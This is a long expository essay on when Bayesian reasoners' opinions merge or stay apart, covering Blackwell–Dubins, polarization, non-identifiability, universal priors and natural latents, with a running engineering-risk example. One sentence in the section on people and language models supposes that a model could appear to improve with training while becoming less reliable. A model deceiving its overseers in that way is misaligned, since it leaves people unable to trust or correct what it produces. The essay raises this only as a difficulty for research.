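In Vovk's version, two gamblers each bet against one of the forecasters, at odds that forecaster considers fair. Each gambler starts with one unit of money and can't go into debt. If a gambler becomes rich, this is evidence against the forecaster they bet against. Vovk shows that the gamblers can coordinate so that the product of their fortunes grows by an amount that depends only on how far apart the forecasts are, whatever the outcomes. For forecasts of 14% and 0.8%, the product grows by about 9% per case. After 69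 such cases it exceeds 400, so at least one gambler must have multiplied their original stake by more than 20. After a single case, the product is only 1.09, which is too small to discredit either A or B.

Dawid and Vovk (2009), in *Jeffreys's law for general games of prediction*, prove a similar result for squared error. The proof applies the midpoint identity given earlier to actual scores instead of excess errors. If two forecasters keep disagreeing substantially, the average of their total losses exceeds the total loss of a third forecaster, who always gives the midpoint, by a growing amount. People can check this without knowing the true probabilities.

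The result depends on the scoring rule. Dawid and Vovk give a counterexample in which forecasts of a fair coin are scored by absolute error. One forecaster always gives heads probability 0 and the other always gives it probability 1. Every forecast has an expected absolute error of 0.5, so neither forecaster falls steadily behind any other forecaster, and the two disagree completely forever.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence of expertise if forecasters can choose their answers strategically. Pomatto and colleagues consider an expert who announces probabilities for all future events and must pass a test that honest, informed experts are likely to pass. If the expert may announce any opinion that satisfies Savage's axioms, someone who knows nothing can pass with almost the same probability by randomizing the announcement in the right way. If the expert may announce only opinions that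 would merge with every compatible opinion, at least one test can't be manipulated this way.

### People and language models

One proposal in AI safety would apply merging to people and language models. People often rely on a text when it seems true to them. This works for ordinary writing because most texts that seem true to a careful reader are true. It may not work for a model trained to produce convincing text, since the model might produce false statements that the reader would never have expected to encounter. If the person and the model assigned the same probabilities to all possible texts, relying on texts that seem true would work as well for the model's writing as for human writing.

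Nobody knows how to build a model with exactly a person's beliefs about text. But people and models both start with very broad expectations and refine them by learning from language. If a person and a model initially ruled out the same things and learned from the same text, then by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem their expectations would converge, even if they began far apart.

The main difficulty is showing that an untrained neural network and an infant's brain satisfy absolute continuity. It is unclear how closely a network would have to imitate the brain to satisfy this condition. Current models' predictions have not merged with people's in the exact sense, since the models predict the next word much better.

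A less ambitious goal is to agree only about a few features of a text, such as whether it seems true and whether it is true. These two features have just four combinations, so a person can easily start with a prior that rules none of them out, then learn from examples how often the model's convincing statements are false. But people need some other way to check whether the statements in those examples are true. For a more complicated feature, such as whether a long plan would work, learning from scratch could take far too much data, and it is an open question how much a person's existing understanding of text would help.

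Other difficulties remain even if the priors are compatible. People may not follow Bayes' rule closely enough when they update their beliefs. Approximate agreement about texts may not limit the loss from acting on them. A model could also behave deceptively, appearing to improve with more training while becoming less reliable. And a system that acts in the world raises questions about the effects of its actions, which people can't answer just by learning which events tend to occur together.

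The theorem also requires shared evidence, but people and language models share only a small part of the evidence each has learned from. A model trains on thousands of times more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people learn from much besides text. The proposal gives some reason to expect them to agree about ordinary writing, where they share plenty of evidence, but less reason to expect agreement about a plan for a project that nobody has tried.

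## How much depends on the beliefs the reasoners start from?

A and B read the same inspection report, accept the same error rates and apply Bayes' rule correctly, so they give opposite advice only because their priors differ. B's prior of 0.1% is close to the point where B's advice would change. With a likelihood ratio of 8 and a decision threshold of 1%, any prior above about 0.13% leads to stopping the project. More shared evidence might bring A and B to agree, but the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees this only for compatible priors, and some evidence increases disagreement.

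### Evidence that drives opinions apart

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, describe two polling experts who forecast an election with four candidates. Their probabilities of each candidate winning are:

| Candidate | Party | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | First | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | Second | 1/3 | 1/4 |
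| 4 | Second | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Expert 1 gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and Expert 2 gives it 7/12. Candidates 1 and 3 then win their primaries, which eliminates the other two. Expert 1's probability for the first party falls to 1/3, while Expert 2's rises to 2/3. Expert 1 thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate, and Expert 2 thinks it has chosen its stronger one.

Nielsen and Stewart show that shared evidence moves two reasoners in opposite directions, away from each other, exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the reasoner with the lower credence and above 1 for the reasoner with the higher credence. In the election, the ratios are 0.7 for Expert 1 and about 1.43 for Expert 2. A and B can't move in opposite directions over the inspection because both accept a ratio of 8, but the warning still increased the gap between them from 1.9 percentage points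 to about 13.

Two reasoners can also agree completely about a proposition and then disagree sharply after learning the same fact. Suppose one person gives a claim, G, a probability of 0.1, and another gives it 0.9. Both believe that a coin is fair and that its next toss has nothing to do with G. The coin and the claim "match" if G is true and the coin lands heads, or if G is false and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, both people give a match a probability of 1/2. If the coin lands heads, a match means that G is true, so their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, a match means that G is false, so they become 0.9 and 0.1. They agreed about the match before the toss even though they disagreed about G all along. Two advisers who agree about a project today could likewise have an underlying disagreement that divides them once they learn more.

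Nielsen and Stewart discuss a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies about whether it deters crime. Both groups became more convinced of their original views. Given the examples above, this pattern alone doesn't prove that anyone reasoned well or badly, though some psychologists considered it irrational by any standard. Whether the participants reasoned well depends on whether they had good grounds for interpreting the studies differently.

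### The Consensus-or-Polarization Law

The experts in these examples could still end up agreeing after seeing more evidence. Nielsen and Stewart examine what happens with unlimited evidence by considering two reasoners, P and Q, who see the same growing body of evidence. They assume that this evidence would eventually settle every question the reasoners have credences about, and that if P gives some finite body of evidence a positive probability, so does Q. But they allow P to give positive probability to a claim that Q gives probability zero if the claim depends on infinitely many observations, such as a claim about a coin's exact long-run frequency of heads.

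P's prior is then a weighted average of two parts. One part, with weight δ, is absolutely continuous with respect to Q's prior. The other, with weight 1 − δ, gives all its probability to an event that Q gives probability zero. Under the Consensus-or-Polarization Law, P gives probability δ to the total variation distance between the two reasoners' posteriors going to 0, and probability 1 − δ to it going to 1, its maximum. P must therefore be certain that they will either merge or become completely opposed, and can't coherently expect the distance to settle at, for example, 0.6.

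We can see why by imagining that a biased coin decides which part of P's prior is correct. If the first part is correct, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies and the reasoners' beliefs merge. If the second part is correct, P becomes certain of something that Q gives probability zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise that probability.

Complete opposition in this sense may have little practical importance. Suppose P gives a 30% probability to a coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 70% evenly over all frequencies from 0 to 1. Q spreads the full 100% evenly, so δ is 0.7. If the coin is fair, P will become almost certain after many tosses that its frequency is exactly 0.5, while Q will always give that possibility zero probability. The distance between them goes to 1, but both will give heads a probability very close to 0.5 on the next toss. Their disagreement would matter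 only for a decision that depends on whether the coin is exactly fair or very nearly fair.

### Why absolute continuity is a strong demand

Absolute continuity requires only that reasoners not rule out what others consider possible, which has little to do with how similar their opinions are. Nielsen and Stewart point out that credences of 0.99 and 0.01 are compatible with it, but credences of one in a million and zero are not. Reasoners can't satisfy it just by giving everything a positive probability, because there are too many infinite sequences of observations for each to have one. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity, and that we have no reason to expect it in many real disputes.

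Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, interpret the failure of absolute continuity in terms of bets. Suppose one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time, and another is certain that it's 60%. On every toss, the first person pays the second $9 for heads and receives $11 for tails. The first expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1 per toss, and the second expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1. By the law of large numbers, each is certain that they will win on average in the long run. Each therefore gives probability zero to the other's long-run win, which the other considers certain, and this violates absolute continuity.

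Miller and Sanchirico construct similar bets for any two reasoners who keep disagreeing by at least some fixed amount. Absolute continuity rules out such bets, so assuming absolute continuity is close to assuming that the disagreement will end.

They also criticize a stronger assumption, the "grain of truth", that the prior gives the true process positive weight. The earlier error limit of ln(1/w) depends on this assumption. A prior can give positive weight to only a countable number of processes (those that one could put in a numbered list), but the possible processes are uncountable. Reasoners therefore have to know a great deal in advance to be sure that the true process is on their list.

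Miller and Sanchirico (1997) argue in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* that priors typically fail to merge. They treat a prior as a list that gives, for each possible history of observations, a probability for the next one. If we fill in two such lists by choosing 1/3 or 2/3 at random for each history, the two priors will differ by 1/3 after about half of all histories, however much data the reasoners have seen. They prove that, for many ways of drawing priors at random, two priors have no chance of merging, even about just the next observation.

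People's priors have more structure than random lists, however. Most people who watch a coin assume that it has some fixed tendency to land heads, and that assumption links their predictions across all histories. Miller and Sanchirico accept that absolute continuity can be reasonable when reasoners agree that the observations are independent draws from one distribution with a few unknown parameters. They conclude that merging requires substantive shared assumptions, which researchers should justify with evidence about how people actually think. A and B share such assumptions about inspections, so more inspections could bring their beliefs closer together. It is less clear that they share a model of how a new type of project might fail.

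### Priors that lead to the wrong answer

An unsuitable prior can also prevent a single reasoner from finding the truth. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that this can happen when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, but not with a coin or a die, as long as the prior doesn't exclude the true probabilities. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior over probability distributions on the positive integers that gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the true distribution, yet the posterior concentrates on a different distribution as data accumulate. In 1965 he proved that the posterior fails to converge on the truth for most combinations of a prior and a true distribution, in a topological sense of "most".

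Some Bayesians responded that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman therefore examined priors that practicing Bayesians had suggested. One was for estimating a quantity from repeated measurements when the errors are symmetric but the shape of their distribution is unknown. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the resulting estimate never converges on the right value, although the ordinary average of the measurements does. In large samples, the estimate is off by a particular amount, with about a 50% chance of being too high and about a 50% chance of being too low.

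The same prior does work if the error distribution rises steadily to a single peak and then falls. Freedman also designed a family of priors on the positive integers that converge whatever the true distribution is, and showed that reasoners can approximate any prior with a member of this family. His results are a good reason to check how a complicated prior behaves before relying on it, because two reasoners who skip that check may become more and more confident in different answers.

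### Confidence in one's own convergence

Even reasoners with Freedman's prior would be certain of finding the truth. Joseph Doob proved in 1948 that the posterior converges on the truth except in cases that together have probability zero under the prior. Freedman's true distribution is one of those cases. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that such theorems are a liability for Bayesians because they require a kind of arrogance. They show that reasoners must be confident they will succeed, but not that they will succeed. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem has the same limitation, since it gives the probability of merging according to the reasoners themselves.

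Belot's argument depends on a topological idea of what is typical. *Pride and Probability* explains that, in some learning problems, the data sequences on which a Bayesian succeeds form a topologically small set, but the Bayesian must still give that set probability one. The two ways of measuring size can conflict even for a fair coin. With probability one, the frequency of heads settles at 1/2, but in a topologically typical sequence it keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1.

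Bayesians can reply that failing on topologically typical sequences doesn't make failure likely, since few people expect a coin to behave like that. Convergence is also topologically typical in several classes of problems. Both points make Belot's objection less worrying, but a reasoner who is confident of converging still might not.

Another reply is to reject countable additivity, which the convergence theorems depend on. Elga (2016) points out in *Bayesian Humility* that Bayesians who don't consider countable additivity a requirement of rationality are free to doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. But Pomatto and colleagues showed that these Bayesians also give up a general guarantee of agreement.

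According to Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019), a reasoner's credences will settle down for certain, rather than just with probability one, only if the prior probability of everything the reasoner learns stays above some fixed positive number. Ordinary coin tossing violates this condition. If someone believes a coin is fair, the exact sequence they have seen after 20 tosses had a prior probability of about one in a million, and that probability halves with each further toss. Nielsen considers the condition extremely strong and suggests that Bayesians may prefer to give up claims to objectivity altogether.

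A less drastic approach looks for more plausible conditions under which opinions merge. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, studies reasoners whose priors a computer could calculate. Their opinions will merge, with probability one, if they agree about which sequences of data are random. Such a sequence has no pattern that an algorithm could exploit, but it still obeys statistical laws; for example, its frequencies settle down. Two reasoners who agree about randomness therefore expect the same broad regularities in the data. This condition is easier to interpret than absolute continuity, but it is still an assumption about the reasoners' beliefs before they see any evidence.

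### Universal priors

Reasoners could try to avoid incompatible priors by adopting a universal prior such as Solomonoff's. It gives some weight to every process that a computer could simulate, and roughly halves that weight for each extra bit in the process's shortest program. But a program's length depends on the programming language. If a translator between two languages takes up c bits, the shortest program for any process is at most c bits longer in one language than in the other, which lowers the process's weight by a factor of at most 2 to the power c.

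This factor doesn't grow as data accumulate. Each universal prior gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so any event with positive probability under one has positive probability under the other. The priors are therefore mutually absolutely continuous, and their predictions merge in the limit.

But the choice of language can make a large difference to any decision based on limited data. If c is 1,000, the factor is about 1 followed by 301 zeros. Much smaller differences would also affect the project. A's prior odds are about 20 times B's, a difference of a little over four bits of program length. One extra bit in favor of danger would double B's prior odds and raise B's posterior from 0.8% to 1.6%, so B would recommend stopping the project.

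*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much harm a bad choice of prior can do. Even for pure prediction, if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the usual limit on errors doesn't guarantee that any of the first m predictions will be right. The consequences are worse for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward.

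Suppose AIXI has two actions to choose from at each step, and only the rewards from the first m steps count. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which every program starts with m extra bits. If the third of these bits is 1, for example, the program swaps the effects of the two actions at the third step. The prior gives equal weight to every combination of swaps, so each action is equally likely to have either effect, and every policy has the same expected lifetime reward. Another of their priors makes AIXI follow almost any chosen policy by giving high probability to worlds that punish every departure from it.

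These languages seem contrived, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. A rule could allow only languages with short translators to and from some standard language, but Leike and Hutter object that people would still have to choose the standard language. They also mention Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find natural languages by averaging over all of them, according to how easily each can simulate the others. It failed because no stable average exists. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) confirms that a bad universal prior can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, although making the agent explore more can help.

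Universal priors thus provide a principled reason to expect agreement eventually. They don't determine what A and B should believe after one inspection.

### Does evidence fix one rational credence?

Uniqueness is the view that, for each body of evidence, only one credence in a proposition is rational. If uniqueness is true, at least one of A and B has the wrong prior. The opposing view, permissivism, holds that the same evidence can allow different credences. As Nielsen explains, Leonard Savage described a version of uniqueness on which people can't reasonably dispute how strongly evidence supports a proposition, just as they can't reasonably dispute whether one statement implies another.

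The philosopher Roger White defended uniqueness in 2005. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent. White asked why the juror should then weigh the evidence instead of taking a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random, since both methods would lead to a permissible belief. If a belief formed by taking the pill would be arbitrary, a belief formed by weighing permissive evidence seems arbitrary too.

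A permissivist can reply that the options don't look equally good to someone who already has a prior. By A's own estimate, switching from 14% to B's 0.8% would make A's expected Brier score about 0.017 worse, which gives A a reason not to take a pill that might produce B's opinion. But B can make the same calculation about switching to A's opinion. The reply explains why each adviser might keep their own credence, but it doesn't help the person who has to choose between them.

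Bayesians disagree about which priors are rational. Zaffora Blando contrasts subjective Bayesians, who require only that credences obey the laws of probability, with objective Bayesians, who add further requirements. One such requirement is to treat similar possibilities symmetrically, but the resulting probabilities depend on how the reasoner divides up the possibilities. For example, a reasoner might give "safe" and "dangerous" a probability of 50% each. If the project could be dangerous in two ways, a crack and subsidence, treating all three possibilities equally makes the probability of danger 67%.

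Another requirement is to match known frequencies. Suppose 2% of all large projects have turned out to be dangerous, but only 0.1% of those built on the same type of rock as the one being assessed. The narrower group seems more relevant, but it may contain too few projects to give a reliable figure, and reasonable people could disagree about how much weight to give it. Under a related principle, credences should match known objective chances. Nielsen and Stewart point out that people rarely know enough of these chances for the principle to determine more than a small part of a prior.

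Uniqueness is hard to apply even if it is true, because nobody has found a generally accepted rule for selecting one prior. Permissivism can still rule out some priors, and some decisions are the same under every permissible prior. For example, if every reasonable prior for the project were between 0.5% and 5%, the warning would justify stopping it whichever one people started from. The dispute affects the decision only if reasonable priors fall on both sides of 0.13%.

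### Are different priors an accident?

Another argument for common priors is based on where priors come from. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson asks what could have caused two people's priors to differ. If the cause was their friends or teachers, we can consider the priors they had before those influences. If those earlier priors were the same, the later disagreement comes from different experiences, which count as information the two people could share. Going back to conception leaves only genes as a source of different priors. Aaronson then asks how confident people should be in an opinion if they know that different genes would have given them the opposite one.

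Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turns this concern into a formal condition. Imagine that reasoners have "pre-priors", which are the credences they would hold if they did not yet know which priors they and others would get. Hanson calls a reasoner pre-rational if their actual prior for an event E satisfies

prior(E) = pre-prior(E, given the priors that everyone received).

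Learning which prior one received should thus work like learning any other fact.

Suppose a random number used in training A and B gave A a prior of 2% and B a prior of 0.1%, and could just as easily have done the reverse. The number has nothing to do with the project's foundations, so A's pre-prior makes danger equally likely in both cases. But pre-rationality requires A's probability to be 2% in one case and 0.1% in the other. These can't both hold, so either A is not pre-rational or A must believe that the random number was somehow correlated with the condition of the foundations.

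Hanson describes two astronomers who disagree about whether the universe is finite, despite having the same data. If they are pre-rational, each must believe that their own prior would have favored a smaller universe only if a smaller universe really were more likely. Each must also believe that the other's prior tracks the size of the universe only to the extent that it correlates with their own. Genetic inheritance can't justify these beliefs, because its rules treat people symmetrically and have no connection to the size of the universe. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

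This would be a strong reason to accept the common prior that Robert Aumann assumed in his theorem about disagreement. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the argument as worth careful attention but not clearly right. One objection is that people can recognize that a different upbringing would have given them different beliefs and still regard those beliefs as mistaken. For example, people today think they would have believed many false things if they had been born in the Middle Ages, but they don't conclude that they should move their present beliefs towards medieval ones.

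Hanson's argument partly answers the objection, because it allows for people today having more information. The objection is stronger when the difference isn't due to information, since reasoners have to use some of their present beliefs to judge whether a process was reliable. Hanson also doesn't require different people to have the same pre-priors, so A and B could still disagree about the reliability of the process that produced each of their priors.

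The argument is most convincing when everyone agrees that chance produced the difference, as with the neural networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained from different random starting values. But it doesn't determine what the corrected prior should be. Averaging A's prior of 2% and B's prior of 0.1% gives 1.05%, which the warning would raise to about 7.8%. Averaging the logarithms of their odds instead gives a prior of about 0.45% and a posterior of about 3.5%. Both posteriors are above the 1% threshold, so B would change sides if it accepted either correction.

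## What if the evidence fits more than one hypothesis equally well?

Reasoners with compatible priors and unlimited shared evidence can still disagree if different hypotheses predict exactly the same observations. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish these hypotheses, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability.

Suppose an instrument under the project's foundations sends either a warning or an all-clear every day. If it is wired correctly, it sends warnings on 70% of days at a dangerous site and on 30% of days at a safe one. If the wiring is reversed, the percentages swap. A and B both think the wiring is 90% likely to be correct, whatever the condition of the foundations. They start from their original priors of 2% and 0.1%, and the instrument then sends warnings on 70% of days for years.

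The foundations may be dangerous and the wiring correct, or the foundations may be safe and the wiring reversed. Both hypotheses predict this record and every later reading equally well. Correct wiring is nine times as probable as reversed wiring, so the record multiplies the odds of danger by 9. This raises A's credence in danger to about 15.5% and B's to about 0.9%, and more readings will never change either figure. With a decision threshold of 1%, A would stop the project and B would go ahead.

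The Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies here because A and B give positive probability to the same four combinations of foundations and wiring. Their forecasts merge as the theorem predicts, and both end up expecting warnings on 70% of future days, but they never learn the payoff-relevant state from the readings. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives an even simpler case, in which an endless run of one signal could come from one state with a perfectly reliable signal or from the other state with a signal that is always wrong.

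The doubt about the wiring has to be fairly large to affect the decision. B would stop the project if the record multiplied the odds by a little over 10, which would happen if both advisers were more than about 91% sure of the wiring. They could also test the instrument at a site whose condition they already know, since the two hypotheses predict different results there. (Some causal models are harder to separate, because they differ only in what would happen if someone intervened.)

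### The limiting posterior

*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies a general version of this problem. In its main example, the world is in one of two states, and two people watch the same endless stream of signals. The signals are independent draws with fixed probabilities that depend on the state, but neither person knows those probabilities exactly.

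Each person has two probability densities over the instrument's long-run rate of warnings. One, f_D, describes the rates they would expect if the site were dangerous, and the other, f_S, the rates they would expect if it were safe. Acemoglu and colleagues assume full support, which means that both densities are above zero at every rate from 0 to 1, so nobody considers any rate impossible in either state.

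Suppose k of the first n readings are warnings. If the site is dangerous, the probability of this record is the average of

r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

over all possible rates r, weighted by f_D. If the site is safe, it is the same average weighted by f_S. As n grows, the expression becomes concentrated around the observed rate, ρ = k/n, so only the densities at ρ matter. Everything else cancels when we divide one average by the other, which leaves

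posterior odds of danger → prior odds × f_D(ρ) / f_S(ρ).

An endless stream of readings therefore has the same effect on beliefs about the site as a single observation of the rate ρ. That observation has a finite likelihood ratio, so neither person ever becomes certain, and their priors continue to matter.

For example, suppose two engineers are both 50% confident that a site is dangerous, and then 70% of the readings are warnings. The first engineer considers a 70% rate four times as likely at a dangerous site as at a safe one, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 and their confidence settles at 80%. The second considers it four times as likely at a safe site, and settles at 20%. The same readings have moved them 60 points apart, but both predict warnings on 70% of days.

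People can also foresee such a disagreement. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, describe an "agreement to eventually disagree" between people who interpret the signals the same way but start from different priors, as A and B do with the wiring. They mention that experts with the same data disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Those who believed it did presumably dismissed contrary reports from inspectors and journalists as biased. Even if both sides had agreed on how often such reports would appear, that would not have settled whether the weapons existed.

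### How a small doubt can prevent agreement

If both people were certain of the rate of warnings in each state, and agreed on those rates, they would eventually agree about the site. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that as doubts about the rates shrink, each person becomes almost certain of learning the truth. But they also prove that for every model without doubts, there is a way to add vanishingly small ones that makes both people almost certain they will end up with substantially different beliefs.

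To illustrate their construction, suppose the first engineer is 99% sure that the rate of warnings will be within half a percentage point of 70% if the site is dangerous, and within half a point of 30% if it is safe. The second is equally sure, but with rates of 72% and 28%. Each spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all possible rates, whether the site is dangerous or safe.

If the long-run rate is 70%, the first engineer's odds of danger rise by a factor of 9,901. The second engineer expected 72% or 28% and considers 70% equally improbable in both states. The second therefore concludes that the instrument is uninformative and keeps their original credence.

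Before the first reading, the first engineer is 99% sure of seeing a rate that will reveal the truth, and equally sure that the second engineer will learn nothing from it. The second believes the reverse. They can't both be right, but neither is reasoning badly, because each trusts their own model of the instrument and expects the other's to fail. If they start with credences of 1/3 and 2/3 and their doubts are very small, their final credences will differ by at least about 1/3 whatever the rate is. On average, each expects the gap to grow to about 5/9.

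Whether people expect to agree after seeing the evidence can affect what they do before it arrives. Suppose a buyer gives an asset a 2/3 chance of paying $1, and its owner gives it 1/3. The buyer names the price and can make an offer now or wait until both have seen the evidence. If the buyer expects them to agree later, waiting has no advantage, and the buyer should offer 33 cents today for an expected gain of 33 cents. But if the buyer expects to learn the truth while the owner learns nothing, waiting is better. There is then a 2/3 chance of paying 33 cents for an asset the buyer knows will pay $1, an expected gain of 44 cents.

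The theorem shows only that some small doubts prevent agreement. If the two engineers had identical densities, each would expect both to learn the truth. The construction is also odd because the first engineer is almost certain of danger if the rate of warnings is 70% but has no idea what to conclude if it is 75%. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore also consider people whose credence in danger never falls as the rate of warnings rises. Small doubts can still leave such people with a substantial chance of lasting disagreement, but no longer make them almost certain of it.

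### Which doubts matter, and when

In their second result, Acemoglu and colleagues show that whether a small doubt is harmful depends on the tails of the densities, meaning how quickly the densities fall as the rate moves away from what the person expected. This holds if the likelihood ratios converge smoothly enough as the doubts shrink.

Suppose the first engineer expects warnings on 60% of days at a dangerous site and 40% at a safe one, while the second expects 80% and 20%. The actual rate is 60%, so the first engineer becomes almost certain that the site is dangerous. The second is surprised whether the site is dangerous or safe, because the rate is 20 points below what they expected at a dangerous site and 40 points above what they expected at a safe one.

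With polynomial tails, the density falls as a power of the distance. If it falls with the square of the distance, an error of 40 points is a quarter as likely as one of 20 points. The second engineer's likelihood ratio is then 4, which moves them from a prior of 50% to only 80%. Making the second engineer more confident shrinks both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 4 and the disagreement remains.

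With exponential tails, such as those of a normal distribution, greater confidence does restore agreement. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the two errors are two and four standard deviations, and the ratio is about 400. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the errors are four and eight standard deviations, and the ratio is about 26 billion, which makes both engineers almost certain of danger.

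Polynomial tails can arise in ordinary situations. Someone whose errors follow a normal distribution, but who doesn't know its variance, may end up with a t-distribution, which has polynomial tails. Agreement can therefore depend on whether people know how large their errors are likely to be. The engineers' disagreement does shrink as their expectations get closer. If they had expected 69% and 71% at a dangerous site, and the rate was 69%, the second engineer would reach 99.75%.

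The third result is that if the doubts are small enough, the two people's beliefs become very close and stay close for as long as we like, but may still separate afterwards. After a few readings, both engineers know only roughly how common warnings are, and they interpret that in the same way. Once they have enough readings to tell 70% from 72%, they interpret the difference in opposite ways.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the expected gap between two people who start at 1/3 and 2/3 first falls, then rises towards 5/9. Even when both people think they know the rates to about three decimal places, the gap starts growing rapidly after about 30 readings.

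### Is full support realistic?

Full support requires people to give at least a tiny probability to warnings being more common at safe sites than at dangerous ones. The 2006 paper shows that if both people are instead certain that most readings will be warnings at a dangerous site and all-clears at a safe one, they will eventually agree, even if they are unsure of the exact rates. But lasting disagreement is possible without full support, for instance when people consider only two rates, 30% and 70%, as in the wiring example.

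Acemoglu and colleagues defend full support by arguing that people without it would behave strangely. Suppose someone is certain that warnings occur on 75% of days at a dangerous site and 25% at a safe one, and then sees 70 warnings in 100 days. Their odds of danger rise by a factor of 3 to the power 40, or about 10 billion billion. If the rate stays at 70% for a century, they will still forecast 75% and attribute the difference to chance, an attitude Liang describes as dogmatic.

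Another of their examples is a university president who hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would help a candidate for promotion, and five would help more. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president should start to doubt what they had heard about the journal. Similarly, nuclear residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons program, while residue everywhere in the country suggests a problem with the measurements.

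These examples make a good case against complete certainty about what evidence means. They are weaker evidence that lasting disagreement is common, because the model gives people only one stream of signals. In practice, people can often check an instrument against known cases or use a different one. Acemoglu and colleagues say that letting people choose what information to gather solves the problem only if it makes the state identifiable.

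For a well-tested instrument, the remaining doubt is probably too small to affect the project, since a likelihood ratio of a little over 10 is enough for A and B to give the same advice. The problem is more serious when nobody has a record of how the available signals relate to the outcome, as with a new type of project. A and B could then have large doubts about what the signals mean.

### Shared predictions and different concepts

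Reasoners who make the same predictions may still think in different terms, just as neural networks with nearly equal outputs can have different internals. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when this can't happen. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable, a hidden quantity in their model. Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee Bob's variable determines Alice's, whichever variable Bob uses.

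A natural latent meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X1 provides no further information about X2 once the variable is known. Both agents' variables must meet this condition. The second, redundancy, is that either X1 or X2 alone is enough to work out the variable.

If Alice's variable is a natural latent, Bob's variable determines it. X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's variable, so that variable must contain any information they share. Alice's variable is information they share, because she can work it out from either X1 or X2.

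Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent variable, since someone who already knows X1 learns nothing more about X2 by seeing X1 again. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, X1 must determine her variable. Bob could also use X2, so X2 must determine it too.

For example, we can accurately estimate the temperature of a gas in equilibrium from either of two well-separated regions. Once we know the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one region gives us almost no information about the other. Any model that fully explains the connection between the regions must therefore contain the temperature in some form.

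The theorem also covers cases that meet its conditions only approximately, as most real cases do. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Alice's variable is whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. Someone who sees only a second batch of 1,000 flips has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about it.

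Two noisy sensors do not meet the conditions. Suppose each reads "yes" half the time, and their readings match on 90% of days. All four combinations of readings occur, so only a constant can be worked out with certainty from either sensor alone. A constant doesn't explain why the readings usually match, so no exact natural latent exists. Alice could use the first sensor's reading as her latent variable, and Bob could use the second's. They would make the same predictions, but their variables would differ on 10% of days.

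Such cases are the norm. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) explains that typical distributions have no exact natural latent, and according to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), one percent noise is enough to destroy an exact latent. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice only when the approximation errors are small.

Alice and Bob's predictions also need to match closely. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost sure the output copies the input, and Bob is almost sure the output is random. Each gives the other's theory about a one in 10^15 chance of being true. By a standard measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, but Alice's natural latent contains the whole message and Bob's contains nothing.

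Readers of the post replied that these agents have very different views of the world, so it isn't surprising that they use different concepts. This seems right, and the difference wouldn't last if they used the channel. After 50 output bits had matched the input, Bob would consider the two theories about equally likely, and after 100 he would be almost certain that Alice was right.

The project's instrument is a harder case. If we divide its readings into two long batches, the rate of warnings is approximately a natural latent, because we can estimate it accurately from either batch and the batches are independent given the rate. A and B can therefore be confident that they both have this concept. But neither batch determines whether the foundations are dangerous, so danger fails the redundancy condition. A model that included the rate of warnings but no variable for the foundations could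 forecast the readings just as well.

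## Why can reasoners who predict the same observations disagree about untried actions?

To choose between stopping the project and going ahead, A and B need to forecast the outcome of each. But people see only the consequences of the actions they take. If every earlier project of this type was cancelled at the planning stage, the shared record contains nothing about what happens after one starts. A and B could agree about everything in that record, and about everything that further cancellations would add to it, and still disagree about what would happen if someone went ahead.

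### Watching and intervening

Suppose a factory records each morning whether a pump is running (X = 1) and whether the water pressure is high (Y = 1). X and Y are each 1 on half of all mornings, and they match on 90% of mornings. One engineer thinks X causes Y because the pump raises the pressure. Another thinks Y causes X because high pressure triggers a switch that starts the pump.

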